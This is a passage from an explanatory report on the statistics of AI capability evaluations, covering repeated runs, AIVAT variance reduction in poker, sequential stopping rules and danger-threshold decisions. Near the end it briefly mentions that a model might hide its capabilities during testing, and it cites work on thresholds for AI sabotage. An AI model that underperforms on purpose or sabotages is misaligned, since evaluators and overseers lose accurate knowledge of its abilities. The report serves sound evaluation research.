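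For a fixed total number of runs, the second term is the same however the evaluator divides them, so it is best to use as many tasks as possible. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which σ_b² is five times σ_w². The standard error is 68% lower with 100 tasks and four runs each than with 10 tasks and 40 runs each.

Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, measured this effect by comparing two ways for a model to search for the answer to a question. They spent about 34 million tokens (the units of text that models process) on each of three designs:

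| Questions | Searches per question | Answers per search | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 points |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 points |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 points |

The design with the most questions was the most precise, but its advantage in dollars over the design with five answers per search was too uncertain to establish.

Lowering a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, is no substitute for asking more questions. When Ning and colleagues set the temperature to zero, repeated answers disagreed 3.4% of the time instead of 14.3%, but the standard error of the comparison hardly changed because little of it came from variation between repeated answers. Changing the temperature also changes the system being tested.

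### How many repeats to buy

New tasks cost money to build. If each task costs c_task and each run costs c_run, a budget B pays for B/(c_task + n × c_run) tasks, and the variance becomes

Var = (σ_b² + σ_w²/n) × (c_task + n × c_run) / B

Multiplying out the brackets gives two terms that depend on n. One, σ_b² × n × c_run, grows with each repeat, and the other, σ_w² × c_task/n, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of runs per task is

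n* = √((c_task/c_run) × (σ_w²/σ_b²))

Suppose a task takes 30 hours to build, as in TasteVal, at $100 an hour, and a run costs $30. (The most expensive run in *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) cost a little over $33.) If σ_b² is 0.15 and σ_w² is 0.10, n* is about 8. The table shows what $100,000 can buy.

| Runs per task | Tasks | Standard error of the pass rate |
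|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 8.7 points |
| 3 | 32 | 7.6 points |
| 8 | 30 | 7.4 points |
| 20 | 27 | 7.6 points |
| 50 | 22 | 8.3 points |

Any number of runs from 3 to 20 is nearly as good as the optimum, so rough guesses about costs and variances are enough to choose one. But with 30 tasks, no number of runs can bring the error below 7.1 points.

The best number of runs per task falls when runs are expensive. It is about two at $397 per run, the average for GPT-6 Astra on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0. It also falls when many systems share the tasks, because each repeat then means another run for every system. For ten systems at $30 per run, it is between two and three. If the tasks already exist and cost nothing, the evaluator should run each one once before repeating any.

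For tests of code-writing, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) estimates the ratio of within-task to between-task variance, σ_w²/σ_b², at 0.28. At that ratio, repeats become worthwhile once a task costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run. Even below that threshold, the evaluator needs at least two runs on some tasks to estimate the two variances separately.

### Runs that succeed and fail together

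The correlation between two runs of the same task, ρ (rho), is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

In the example above it is 0.6. For estimating performance on tasks in general, n runs of one task are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

runs on different tasks. At ρ = 0.6, eight runs are worth about 1.5, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.7.

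Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents up to 64 times per question on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools, and found values of ρ from 0.30 to 0.77. They treat a high ρ as a sign that an agent is consistent, but adding both trivial and impossible tasks also raises ρ, even if the agent doesn't change.

They also give a formula for confidence intervals that treats all runs as independent. With 30 tasks and eight runs each, it would give a standard error of 3.2 points. The correct standard error is 7.4 points for tasks of this kind in general and 2.0 points for these 30 tasks alone.

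Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the system either passed every time or failed every time. This would have happened in only about 60% of the sets if the runs had been independent, with the pass rates that METR's curve predicts from how long the tasks take humans. Six independent runs with a 50% chance of success would all have the same result just 3% of the time. The excess is probably mainly due to differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, which GPT-5's results showed. Nguyen and Fithian's model therefore gives repeated runs less weight than the same number of independent runs would get.

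Other tasks give less consistent results. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) tested many agent configurations on four tasks, including redshift estimation. In 42% of the combinations of configuration and task, the agent finished in some runs but not in others, and this share ranged from 18% to 72% by task. Repeated runs are more useful on such tasks because a single run is a poor guide.

### When repeats are worth buying

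To measure how reliably a system can carry out one particular dangerous task, an evaluator should spend the whole budget for that question on repeats, because σ_b² is irrelevant. The evaluator should then decide which kind of reliability matters. For a task with pass rate p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance that all k attempts succeed, called pass^k, is p^k. With a pass rate of 30%, five attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success and a 0.2% chance that all five succeed. Pass@k matters if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, but if one failure would alert the defender, the single-attempt rate matters instead.

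To estimate pass@k from n runs with c successes, Milletarì and Kundu use

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With 6 successes in 20 runs and k = 5, this gives 87%. Putting the observed 30% straight into the first formula gives 83%, which on average is too low.

Repeated runs also show whether a system fails the same tasks every time or fails each task some of the time. A system that always passes half its tasks and never passes the others has a pass rate of 50%, and so does one that passes every task half the time. But their average pass@5, the chance of passing a task at least once in five attempts, is 50% for the first and 97% for the second. Milletarì and Kundu found a similar pattern when they compared a model before and after extra training. The trained model had a clearly higher pass rate, but with five attempts per task the difference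 was no longer statistically significant. The training had probably made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve.

Agreement between runs can also help show where agents fail within a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that if tasks differ in difficulty, an agent's risk of failure can stay constant or rise as it gets further into a task and still produce the time-horizon curve that some analysts have taken as evidence of falling risk. Repeated runs can distinguish these cases, but only under further assumptions.

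If the evaluator only cares about a fixed set of tasks, each task should get runs in proportion to the standard deviation of its results, according to *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026). A task with a 50% pass rate would get 2.3 times as many runs as one with a 5% pass rate. Allocating runs using standard deviations estimated from a small pilot can work worse than giving every task the same number. With three pilot runs, a task with a 50% pass rate has a one in four chance of passing all three or failing all three, which would make it look as if it needed no more runs.

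### Why poker matches are so long

Luck is a bigger problem in poker than in most agent tests. Poker research usually uses heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, in which two players hold private cards, share other cards dealt face up, and can bet as much as they have. In 2017, the program Libratus beat four professionals at this game. The match took 20 days, with play from morning to evening, and had a prize pool of $200,000 (Kim and Sandholm, 2026, *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*).

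An earlier match shows why so much play was necessary. In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands against the program Claudico and won by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands. (The big blind is a compulsory bet that serves as a unit of stakes.) Professionals consider that margin huge, but it was on the edge of statistical significance. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports simulations in which the result of a single hand had a standard deviation of 13 big blinds. With that much variation, the standard error after 80,000 hands is 4.6 big blinds per 100 hands, so the 95% interval extends about 9 big blinds to either side of the measured margin.

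### How AIVAT subtracts luck

AIVAT, the method that Burch and colleagues introduced, removes much of the luck from each hand's result. It needs a record of every card, the exact probabilities with which at least one player chooses its actions, and rough estimates of how much each position is worth to that player. A computer program can supply these probabilities, but a person can't. The calculation has four steps:

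1. Before the match, the evaluator fixes the position values, for example by having a program play many hands against itself.
2. Wherever the dealer turned up a card, the evaluator takes the average value of all the cards that could have come, weighted by their probabilities, and subtracts the value of the card that did come. This difference is the correction.
3. The evaluator does the same for each decision by the player whose probabilities are known. Good players randomize, so a lucky choice between calling and raising is like a lucky card.
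4. The opponent couldn't see that player's private cards and would have acted the same whatever they were. The evaluator therefore replaces the hand's result with an average over all the private cards the player could have held, weighted by how likely it was to hold them and play that way. Adding the corrections gives the adjusted result. (The corrections use the same kind of average.)

Suppose the last card helps the player one time in four. The evaluator's estimate of the position is +12 big blinds if the card helps and −4 if it doesn't, for an average of 0. If the card helps and the player wins 15, the adjusted result is 15 − 12 = 3. If it doesn't help and the player loses 5, the adjusted result is −5 + 4 = −1.

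The corrections introduce no bias, because they average zero over many hands: ¼ × (−12) + ¾ × 4 = 0. Wrong values make the method less precise, but the corrections still average zero. For example, if the evaluator had valued the good card at +20, the average would be 2 and the corrections would be −18 and +6, which gives ¼ × (−18) + ¾ × 6 = 0.

The opponent's decisions get no correction if nobody knows their probabilities, as *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) points out, so some luck remains.

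### How many hands it saves

In Burch and colleagues' simulations of no-limit hold'em, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by about 69%. The number of hands needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so AIVAT cut that number more than tenfold. In a tiny version of poker with nearly perfect position values, the standard deviation fell by 99.8%, but it fell by only 48% to 75% when one player used a very different style from the one the values were based on.

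AIVAT can reverse the apparent result of a match. After 10,000 hands at tables with five people, the program Pluribus was losing 7.0 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 8.8. AIVAT changed the estimate to a win of 4.8, with a standard error of 2.5. A related method that corrects only for the cards reduced the standard error only to 8.5, so most of AIVAT's reduction probably came from knowing how Pluribus chose its actions.

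Testing a language model this way requires knowing its opponent's probabilities but not the model's own. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), language models each played 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a program that plays close to a theoretically unbeatable strategy. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands, plus or minus 3. The most expensive, GPT-5.4, cost $1,915 and took 636 hours of running time.

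*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) used the same opponent to test models given written advice from poker experts, and each model played at least 5,000 hands. Provost and colleagues estimate that AIVAT reduces the number of hands needed tenfold, so matching that precision without it would take about 50,000 hands. At $0.07 to $0.30 per hand, this would have cost $3,500 to $15,000 per model instead of $350 to $1,500. The saving depends on the players. In Provost and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 4.6's margin of error was almost three times as wide as GPT-5.3's after the same number of hands, so Claude Opus 4.6 would need about eight times as many hands for equal precision.

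Even with AIVAT, 5,000 hands are too few to separate players of similar strength. With expert advice, GPT-5.5 lost 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands and Opus 4.6 lost 8.0, with standard errors of 2.1 and 2.9. Confirming a gap that size would take about ten times as many hands and cost roughly $18,000 for the two models.

### How AIVAT can mislead

The proof that AIVAT is unbiased assumes that nobody chose the position values after seeing the results. Kim and Sandholm violated this assumption on purpose, using the 10,000 Pluribus hands. When they adjusted the values to minimize the variance, all 14 players appeared to win by more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. When they instead chose values to support a particular conclusion, they could "prove" from the same hands that every player had won and that every player had lost.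 They know of no published match where this has happened, but evaluators should publish the function that assigns the values before the first hand.

Kim and Sandholm also propose giving less weight to hands where the position values are uncertain. This reduced the standard error from 9.9 to 7.5 big blinds per 100 hands, equivalent to needing 43% fewer hands. But the unadjusted results had a standard error of 8.8, so their value function had increased the error before the weighting. Compared with no adjustment, the weighted method needs about 27% fewer hands. The weighting can introduce bias if the uncertain hands tend to be unusually good or bad ones, though they estimated the bias to be small here.

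Even a precise result can miss some of a player's weaknesses. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so a predictable player may lose no more to it than an unpredictable one. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock breaks even on average against an opponent who chooses at random, but would lose every game to an opponent who noticed the pattern. Provost and colleagues therefore warn that their test captures only some kinds of mistake.

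### Removing luck from other tests

The same idea can correct for a sample of tasks that happens to be easier or harder than the full bank. Suppose an evaluator can run a new system on only 20 of the 200 tasks in a bank, but has an older system's results on all 200. If the older system passed 60% of the 20 tasks but only 50% of the bank, the sample was probably easier than the bank, and the evaluator should lower the new system's score. If r is the correlation between the two systems' results on a task, the best such correction multiplies the variance of the estimated score by 1 − r². With r = 0.7, this roughly halves the variance, as running 40 tasks without the correction would.

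To compare two systems, the evaluator should give both the same tasks, so that an easy selection helps both. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) shows that the variance of the difference splits into the same two parts as before, one from the choice of tasks and one from chance within them. In the earlier example of 30 tasks with eight runs each, the difference between two such systems has a standard error of 10.4 points if they are given separate sets of tasks. If they share the tasks and their true pass rates have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to 5.3 points. Sharing tasks reduces the error from the choice of tasks but not the error from chance within them, so repeated runs become more worthwhile. Here, the best number of runs per task rises from about 6 to 13.

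Published figures can exaggerate the benefit. On 104 customer-support tasks for a bank, Milletarì and Kundu report pass rates of 47.9% before training and 62.4% after, with standard errors of 3.0 and 3.4 points. They report a standard error of only 1.2 points for the difference between the two rates. If each model ran 20 times per task, random variation between runs of the same task would account for those 1.2 points by itself. The standard error of the difference therefore seems to leave out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which the other two standard errors include.

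In contests, the players can swap sides and replay the same deal or starting position, as Stockfish's testers do with unbalanced openings. The two games then count as one result. Human players would remember the first game, so the evaluator should use different people for each game.

Tests of different agents can use the same random seeds, the numbers that determine a simulation's random events, so that each agent faces the same network with the same faults at the same moments. This works best for events that don't depend on what the agents do, because once their actions differ, the same seed may produce different situations. Using only a few seeds is risky for the same reason as using only a few tasks, because both are small samples.

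### Partial credit

Recording how far an agent got before it failed adds information, as it did with RAND's attack chains, but partial credit may measure something other than the ability to finish. Suppose an attack has five stages. System A always completes the first four and never the fifth, so its partial-credit score is 80%. System B completes all five stages 60% of the time and otherwise fails at the first, so it scores 60%. Partial credit ranks A higher, although only B can carry out the attack.

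The evaluator can avoid this by using the stages to estimate the chance of full success. Suppose an attack has four stages, and an agent that reaches a stage completes it 30% of the time. The chance of completing all four is 0.8%, so 100 full runs would have a 44% chance of producing no successes. If the evaluator instead saved the system's state at the start of each stage and ran each stage 25 times from there, the estimate would have little more than half the error, and the runs would be shorter.

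This assumes that a stage is equally hard whether the agent starts there or reaches it partway through a longer task. Zhao tested a related assumption in four experiments by giving two openly available models a shorter and a longer version of the same problem. Each time, the models were less accurate on the shared first steps when the task had twice as many steps. The longer prompts seemed to explain much of the drop. An agent that starts from a clean saved state may likewise do better than one that reaches the same stage after hours of work, with a long and confusing history. The evaluator should therefore include some complete runs and check whether earlier systems' partial results predicted which of those systems could finish.

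## When to stop, and deciding whether a danger threshold is crossed

Most of the methods so far aim to estimate ability precisely. Someone deciding whether to release a model often only needs to know whether it is above or below a danger threshold, the level of capability at which its developer or a regulator has said that further safeguards are needed. A rough estimate is enough if the model is far from the threshold, but if it is almost exactly at the threshold, even hundreds of trials may not show which side it is on.

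### Tasks at the threshold

Evaluators estimate a system's ability with tasks matched to that ability, but to decide whether the system has crossed a danger threshold, they do better to use tasks that a system exactly at the threshold would pass half the time.

To decide whether a system has crossed a danger threshold, an evaluator only needs to know which side of the threshold its ability is on, so tasks at the threshold's difficulty can be more useful than tasks matched to the system's ability. Suppose the threshold is at 0, the system's ability is −3, and all tasks have a discrimination of 1. A task at difficulty −3 gives 5.5 times as much Fisher information about ability as a task at difficulty 0, but the evaluator doesn't need to distinguish an ability of −3 from one of −2.5. The system would pass only 5% of tasks at difficulty 0, so a handful of failures there is enough to put it below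 the threshold. If the system's ability is instead close to 0, these tasks also match its ability, so they give the most information in the cases that are hardest to decide.

Tasks at the threshold also require less trust in the item response curve. An evaluator who ran only easy tasks would have to use the curve to predict how the system would do on hard ones. If the curve were exactly right, using tasks halfway between the system's ability and the threshold would let the evaluator stop after three straight failures instead of four under the stopping rule described below, but running one fewer task is a small benefit for such a strong assumption.

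An adaptive test that matches tasks to the system's estimated ability can end up choosing tasks far from the danger threshold. If the goal is to decide whether the system has crossed that threshold, the test should choose tasks near it. Gekker and colleagues add that experts should agree on what counts as crossing the threshold while they design the test, because a dispute is more damaging after the results are in.

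### Wald's test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s for quality control in factories. The evaluator chooses two pass rates, one clearly below the threshold and one clearly above it, and updates a ratio after each trial:

ratio = chance of the results so far at the higher rate / chance of the results so far at the lower rate

Let α be the accepted chance of a false alarm and β the accepted chance of a missed danger. The test ends with a verdict of "above" when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, and "below" when it falls to β/(1 − α).

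For example, a test might compare pass rates of 30% and 70%, which are 0.85 units of ability below and above the threshold if discrimination is 1. With both error rates set at 5%, the limits for the likelihood ratio are 19 and 1/19. Each pass multiplies the ratio by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and each failure divides it by the same number, so only the difference between the number of passes and failures matters. A lead of three passes gives a ratio of 12.7 and a lead of four gives 29.6, so the test stops when either passes or failures lead by four. A system that passes twice, fails once and then passes three times is judged to be above the threshold after six trials.

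The actual error rate is 3.3%, not 5%, because the ratio exceeds the limit when it crosses it, rather than equaling it exactly. The table shows how the test performs at different true pass rates.

| True pass rate | Chance of the verdict "above" | Average number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 9.3 |
| 40% | 16% | 13.4 |
| 50% | 50% | 16 |
| 60% | 84% | 13.4 |
| 70% | 97% | 9.3 |
| 95% | over 99.9% | 4.4 |

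A fixed-length test that checks whether the system passes more than half its trials needs 19 trials to reach the same error rate. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, when the true pass rate is either of the two chosen values, no test with the same error rates needs fewer trials on average than the sequential test.

Some tests still run long, with about 7% undecided after 19 trials if the true pass rate is 70%, and 29% if it is 50%. The evaluator should decide in advance on a maximum number of trials and how to treat a test that reaches it. If missing a danger is worse than a false alarm, an undecided result should count as "above". The calculation also assumes independent trials, so each one should use a different task if possible. If the tasks vary in difficulty, each result multiplies the ratio by a different amount, which the evaluator can calculate from the item response curve.

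*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses Wald's sequential test to decide whether a change to an agent has made it worse. With a fixed-length test, detecting a drop of ten percentage points takes about 100 runs per scenario. For 50 scenarios, at $5 to $15 per run, one check would cost $25,000 to $75,000. In experiments with five models, the sequential test reduced the number of runs by 78%. Those runs cost only about three cents each, so the tasks were much simpler than the long ones used in dangerous-capability tests, but the calculation for when to stop is the same.

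### Looking early without adding errors

An evaluator with no formal stopping rule might calculate an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every batch of trials and stop as soon as it excludes the threshold. If the system is exactly at the threshold, a single planned look has a 5% chance of wrongly excluding it. The chance that at least one look does so rises to 14% with five evenly spaced looks and 25% with 20, because each look is another chance for random variation to push the interval to one side of the threshold. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps looking forever is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

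Anytime-valid methods keep the error rate under control however often the evaluator looks. Many of them use an e-process, which works like a gambler's winnings. Suppose the evaluator bets against the claim that a system's pass rate is at most 30%, starting with $1. After each trial,

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(X − 0.3))

where X is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and λ is the size of the bet, fixed before the trial. If the claim is true, no way of betting makes money on average. The chance that the wealth ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20, a result called Ville's inequality. An evaluator who rejects the claim at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of rejecting it wrongly, even with a look after every trial.

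With λ = 1.9, a pass multiplies the wealth by 2.33 and a failure by 0.43, exactly as in Wald's test. Four more passes than failures turn $1 into about $30. The betting version is more flexible because the evaluator can change the size of the bet, pause, or extend the test based on earlier results. *CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes to evaluate a single model on the most informative questions, with a guarantee that holds at every round. The model must be fixed before the evaluator draws the pool of questions.

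Zhou and colleagues apply the idea to audits in which a person looks for weaknesses by hand, typically with only 10 to 50 cases. The auditor bets that the system does badly on whichever group of cases looks most suspicious, and can switch groups at any time. Sometimes about 20 observations were enough for a firm conclusion. But passing such an audit shows that the system has no serious weakness only if the auditor's search would be certain to find one eventually. The same is true of a search for dangerous abilities.

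A different approach is to stop when the estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that by default stops a test when a 97% interval for the score is less than five percentage points wide. In nine trials, each with about 200 questions and ten planned attempts per question, optstop would have skipped 57% to 97% of the attempts and changed the scores by an average of 0.6 points.

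Optstop's intervals are Bayesian. They keep their meaning under any stopping rule if the statistical model and its prior are right, but they don't guarantee an error rate. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. That may be acceptable for describing an AI model's performance, but it is a serious problem if the interval is used to decide whether the model needs safeguards. A precision rule can also waste trials on an easy decision. For example, showing that a pass rate near 10% is below a 50% threshold doesn't require estimating it to within 2.5 percentage points.

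### Choosing comparisons and stopping together

*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) combines e-processes with a method for actively choosing which models to compare and which prompts to use. Each pair of models has two e-processes, which measure the evidence for each model being better. Voting on the pair stops when either e-process reaches a set limit. A sorting algorithm then uses the winner to choose the next pair.

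Another language model predicts which prompts are likely to produce a clear preference, and the method picks those prompts more often. It gives votes on them less weight so that the extra picks don't bias the result. It also accepts a higher risk of error on pairs of models that are expensive to separate or nearly tied, because swapping two nearly equal models does little harm to the ranking.

On three preference datasets, the best version needed 7% to 22% of the available votes. On votes from LMArena, Chatbot Arena's successor, its ranking agreed with 61.0% of people's preferences, compared with 62.6% for a Bradley–Terry ranking based on every vote and 50% for a random order. Most of the saving probably came from early stopping and sorting, because choosing prompts this way beat random prompts in only 57% to 59% of comparisons.

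Choosing the prompts with the most uncertain outcome did worse than choosing at random, because a prompt on which voters split evenly gives no hint about which model they prefer overall. This is consistent with the rule that even contests are the most informative. That rule applies to a system matched against a task, where a small change in ability would change the pass rate.

The method's guarantee also depends on having enough votes to finish. On the collection with fewer than 100 votes per pair, it picked the wrong winner about 14% of the time, although the target was 5%. All of this evidence comes from stored human votes. Early stopping is more valuable for agent runs because they are slower and more expensive, but evaluators would first have to build a large enough stock of comparable tasks.

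### When a missed danger costs more than a false alarm

Equal error rates make sense only if both mistakes are equally bad and equally likely. According to Gekker and colleagues, an evaluation that misses a dangerous capability can lead to a harmful release, while one that is too strict restricts useful models and may make people less willing to believe a later warning.

Suppose a missed danger would cost $100 million and unnecessary safeguards would cost $10 million. Adding safeguards has the lower expected cost when the probability that the system is above the threshold exceeds 10/(10 + 100), or about 9%. A developer who thinks the probability is 50% and can't run any tests should therefore add them, at an expected loss of $5 million.

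Testing reduces this loss. The table compares three stopping rules for a system whose pass rate is equally likely to be 30% (safe) or 70% (dangerous).

| Lead needed for "above" | Lead needed for "below" | Missed dangers | False alarms | Expected loss | Average trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 passes | 4 failures | 3.3% | 3.3% | $1.8 million | 9.3 |
| 3 passes | 5 failures | 1.3% | 7.8% | $1.1 million | 9.1 |
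| 2 passes | 6 failures | 0.5% | 18.3% | $1.2 million | 8.1 |

Requiring more evidence for "below" than for "above" cuts the expected loss by 40% without adding trials. Going further makes false alarms so common that the loss rises again. The best rule also depends on the starting probability. If the developer thought there was only a 20% chance the system was dangerous, the rules in the top two rows would be almost equally good.

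With stakes this high, the evaluator should also test for longer. Requiring a lead of three passes or six failures reduces the expected loss to about $0.7 million, and takes only about one more trial on average than the rules in the top two rows. Even an agent run that costs hundreds of dollars is cheap by comparison. The number of good tasks or the time before release is more likely to limit testing than cost is.

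### What a run of failures can rule out

If a system fails all ten of its trials, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because a system with that rate has a 5% chance of failing ten times in a row. In general, the 95% upper limit after n failures and no successes is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n for larger numbers. It is 9.5% after 30 failures, 3% after 100 and 1% after 300.

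Gekker and colleagues give an example in which the threshold is a 10% chance that a model writes code that spreads through a network and causes damage. Ruling out a 10% rate at 95% confidence takes 29 straight failures, and ruling out a 0.1% rate takes about 3,000. GPT-6 Astra's failures in the tests by Li and colleagues cost an average of $664 each, so 3,000 failures at that price would cost about $2 million.

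Such low rates matter when many people use a model. If attackers made 10,000 attempts with a success rate of 0.1%, about ten would succeed. *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds* (Duvenaud, 2024) describes how a team at Anthropic set a threshold for sabotage by AI models. The team measured what happened in single interactions, used the results to simulate the hundreds of thousands of interactions in a year of use, and worked backwards to the threshold.

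Precision-based stopping is especially risky here because a long run of failures produces a narrow interval near zero, so the evaluator stops just before a rare success might appear. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore treats the interval as five times wider than it is. Pilditch tested this safeguard separately because even the weakest result in the nine main trials was about 5%.

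### Estimating rare successes from milestones

The stage-by-stage estimate from the last section is also called the milestone method. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used it for dangerous tasks that agents rarely or never finished. If an agent must complete n milestones in order,

P(success) = P(milestone 1) × P(milestone 2 after 1) × … × P(milestone n after n − 1)

Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent completes each 5% of the time, for an overall success rate of 1 in 400. In 100 full runs, there is a 78% chance of no successes, and about 95 runs fail at the first milestone and so provide no information about the second. Running 100 attempts at each milestone instead makes the variance of the estimated overall success rate almost ten times smaller. This can take a similar amount of compute, since each attempt covers only part of the task.

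Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the method on ten tasks that agents could sometimes finish, so they could compare its estimates with real success rates. They used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 100 full runs per task and 100 attempts per milestone. When they counted a run as a success only if the agent had completed every milestone in order, the true rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval on one task. When they counted any run with a correct final answer as a success, the true rate fell outside the interval on seven of the ten tasks, and the method consistently underestimated it.

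The agents had found other routes to the answer. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks with a natural order, so the error would probably be larger on open-ended work, such as fixing several bugs in a large program, where an agent can start anywhere. The method therefore tends to underestimate the success rate, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. It suits tasks with only one practical route. On other tasks, an evaluator should treat its result as closer to a lower limit on the success rate than to an estimate.

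Phuong and colleagues used a fallback method to estimate success rates on milestones that agents never completed. At each step, the model proposes several actions, ranked by how likely it is to choose them, and a human expert picks the first one that would make progress. If the expert picks action number i, the estimated chance of success is multiplied by 1/(i(i + 1)). This halves the estimate even when the model's top choice is right, so a model whose top choice was right at all ten steps of a task would get an estimated success rate of 1 in 1,024. In Højmark and colleagues' experiments, the method underestimated the success rate on every task, and its estimates had little relation to the true rates. They suggest borrowing better methods from other fields that study rare events.

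### The case for harder tests

Many dangerous-capability tests can provide evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but not that it has one. A model that can't explain why a laboratory procedure failed probably can't guide a novice through making a biological weapon. But being able to explain the failure may not be enough, because the novice lacks practical skills and may not know what to ask. Developers then build a somewhat harder test, the next model passes that one too, and they still can't tell whether the model is dangerous.

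When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its safety policy, it described a "zone of ambiguity" around biological risks. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But these results aren't enough to argue strongly that the risk is high, which makes it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act.

One proposed remedy is to first agree on a result that would justify very costly safeguards, then build a test that could produce it. For biological weapons, the test might be a trial in which novices try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with an AI mentor and half with only the internet.

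Such a trial would be expensive. If AI raised the success rate from 5% to 15%, the trial would need about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $50,000 per person, it would cost $14 million. It would also be slow. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

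A harder test is also worse at showing that a model is safe. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being dangerous. On an easy test, 95% of dangerous models and 60% of safe ones pass, while on a hard test, 50% of dangerous models and 2% of safe ones pass. The table gives the probability that the model is dangerous after each result.

| | Probability of danger after a pass | Probability of danger after a failure |
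|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 61% | 11% |
| Hard test | 96% | 34% |

Evaluators need easy tests to rule danger out and hard tests to confirm it. Duvenaud notes that it is simple to invent a task so difficult that success would be frightening, but that failing such a task is very weak evidence of safety.

Even failure on an easy test is reassuring only if the evaluators drew out the model's full capabilities. In one contest, Palisade's own agents solved at most five challenges, while another team's agent solved 20. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than the company puts into testing it, and concludes that evaluations should be conservative. A model might also hide what it can do. Duvenaud's team built four evaluations, one of them on this risk.

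### Thresholds in developers' policies

Developers define their thresholds in words, so evaluators have to translate them into tasks and pass rates. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, a model crosses one threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Another threshold applies when models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or when automation dramatically speeds up AI progress. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. In unclear cases, it has added the safeguards anyway, which is the right choice under the calculation above when missing a danger is the worse mistake.

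Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. A false alarm at the Critical level could therefore interrupt research as well as delay a product, so the best error rates may differ between the two levels. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

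Google sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The gap between the two should depend on how fast capabilities are growing. Suppose a critical level corresponded to a time horizon of 40 hours and the next assessment was six months away. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, it will grow about 2.6-fold by then, so the alert threshold should be no higher than about 15 hours. If the measured horizon could easily be half the true one, the threshold should be about 8 hours.

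## When a single ability score misleads

Efficient test designs assume that one number describes a system's ability and that a smooth curve converts that number into a chance of success on each task. A long test gives the evaluator many chances to notice results that contradict these assumptions, but a test of 20 well-chosen trials gives very few.

*A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ability estimate is independent of the choice of tasks only if the statistical model is correct. If the tasks require several abilities and the statistical model includes only one, the estimate is biased. A task can also favour one family of AI systems over another of equal ability, for example because their training data differ.

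Faulty tasks can be just as misleading. About 8.8% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, contain errors. One answer key accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". When researchers removed the faulty questions, DeepSeek-R1 rose from ninth to second place among 11 models. They found these questions by running statistical checks on many models' answers, which an evaluator with 40 tasks and five earlier systems can't do.

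An ability estimate can still be useful when some questions don't follow the assumed curve. *The (non)impact of misfitting items in computerized adaptive testing* (2022) simulated adaptive tests in which up to 30% of the questions didn't fit. The estimates were only slightly more biased, but when 30% didn't fit, the calculated standard error tended to be too small.

### Three abilities in eight safety benchmarks

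One number can be a poor summary of how safely a model behaves. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 language models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 questions. They estimated each model's ability separately on each benchmark, then used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying numbers that could account for the correlations between the eight abilities.

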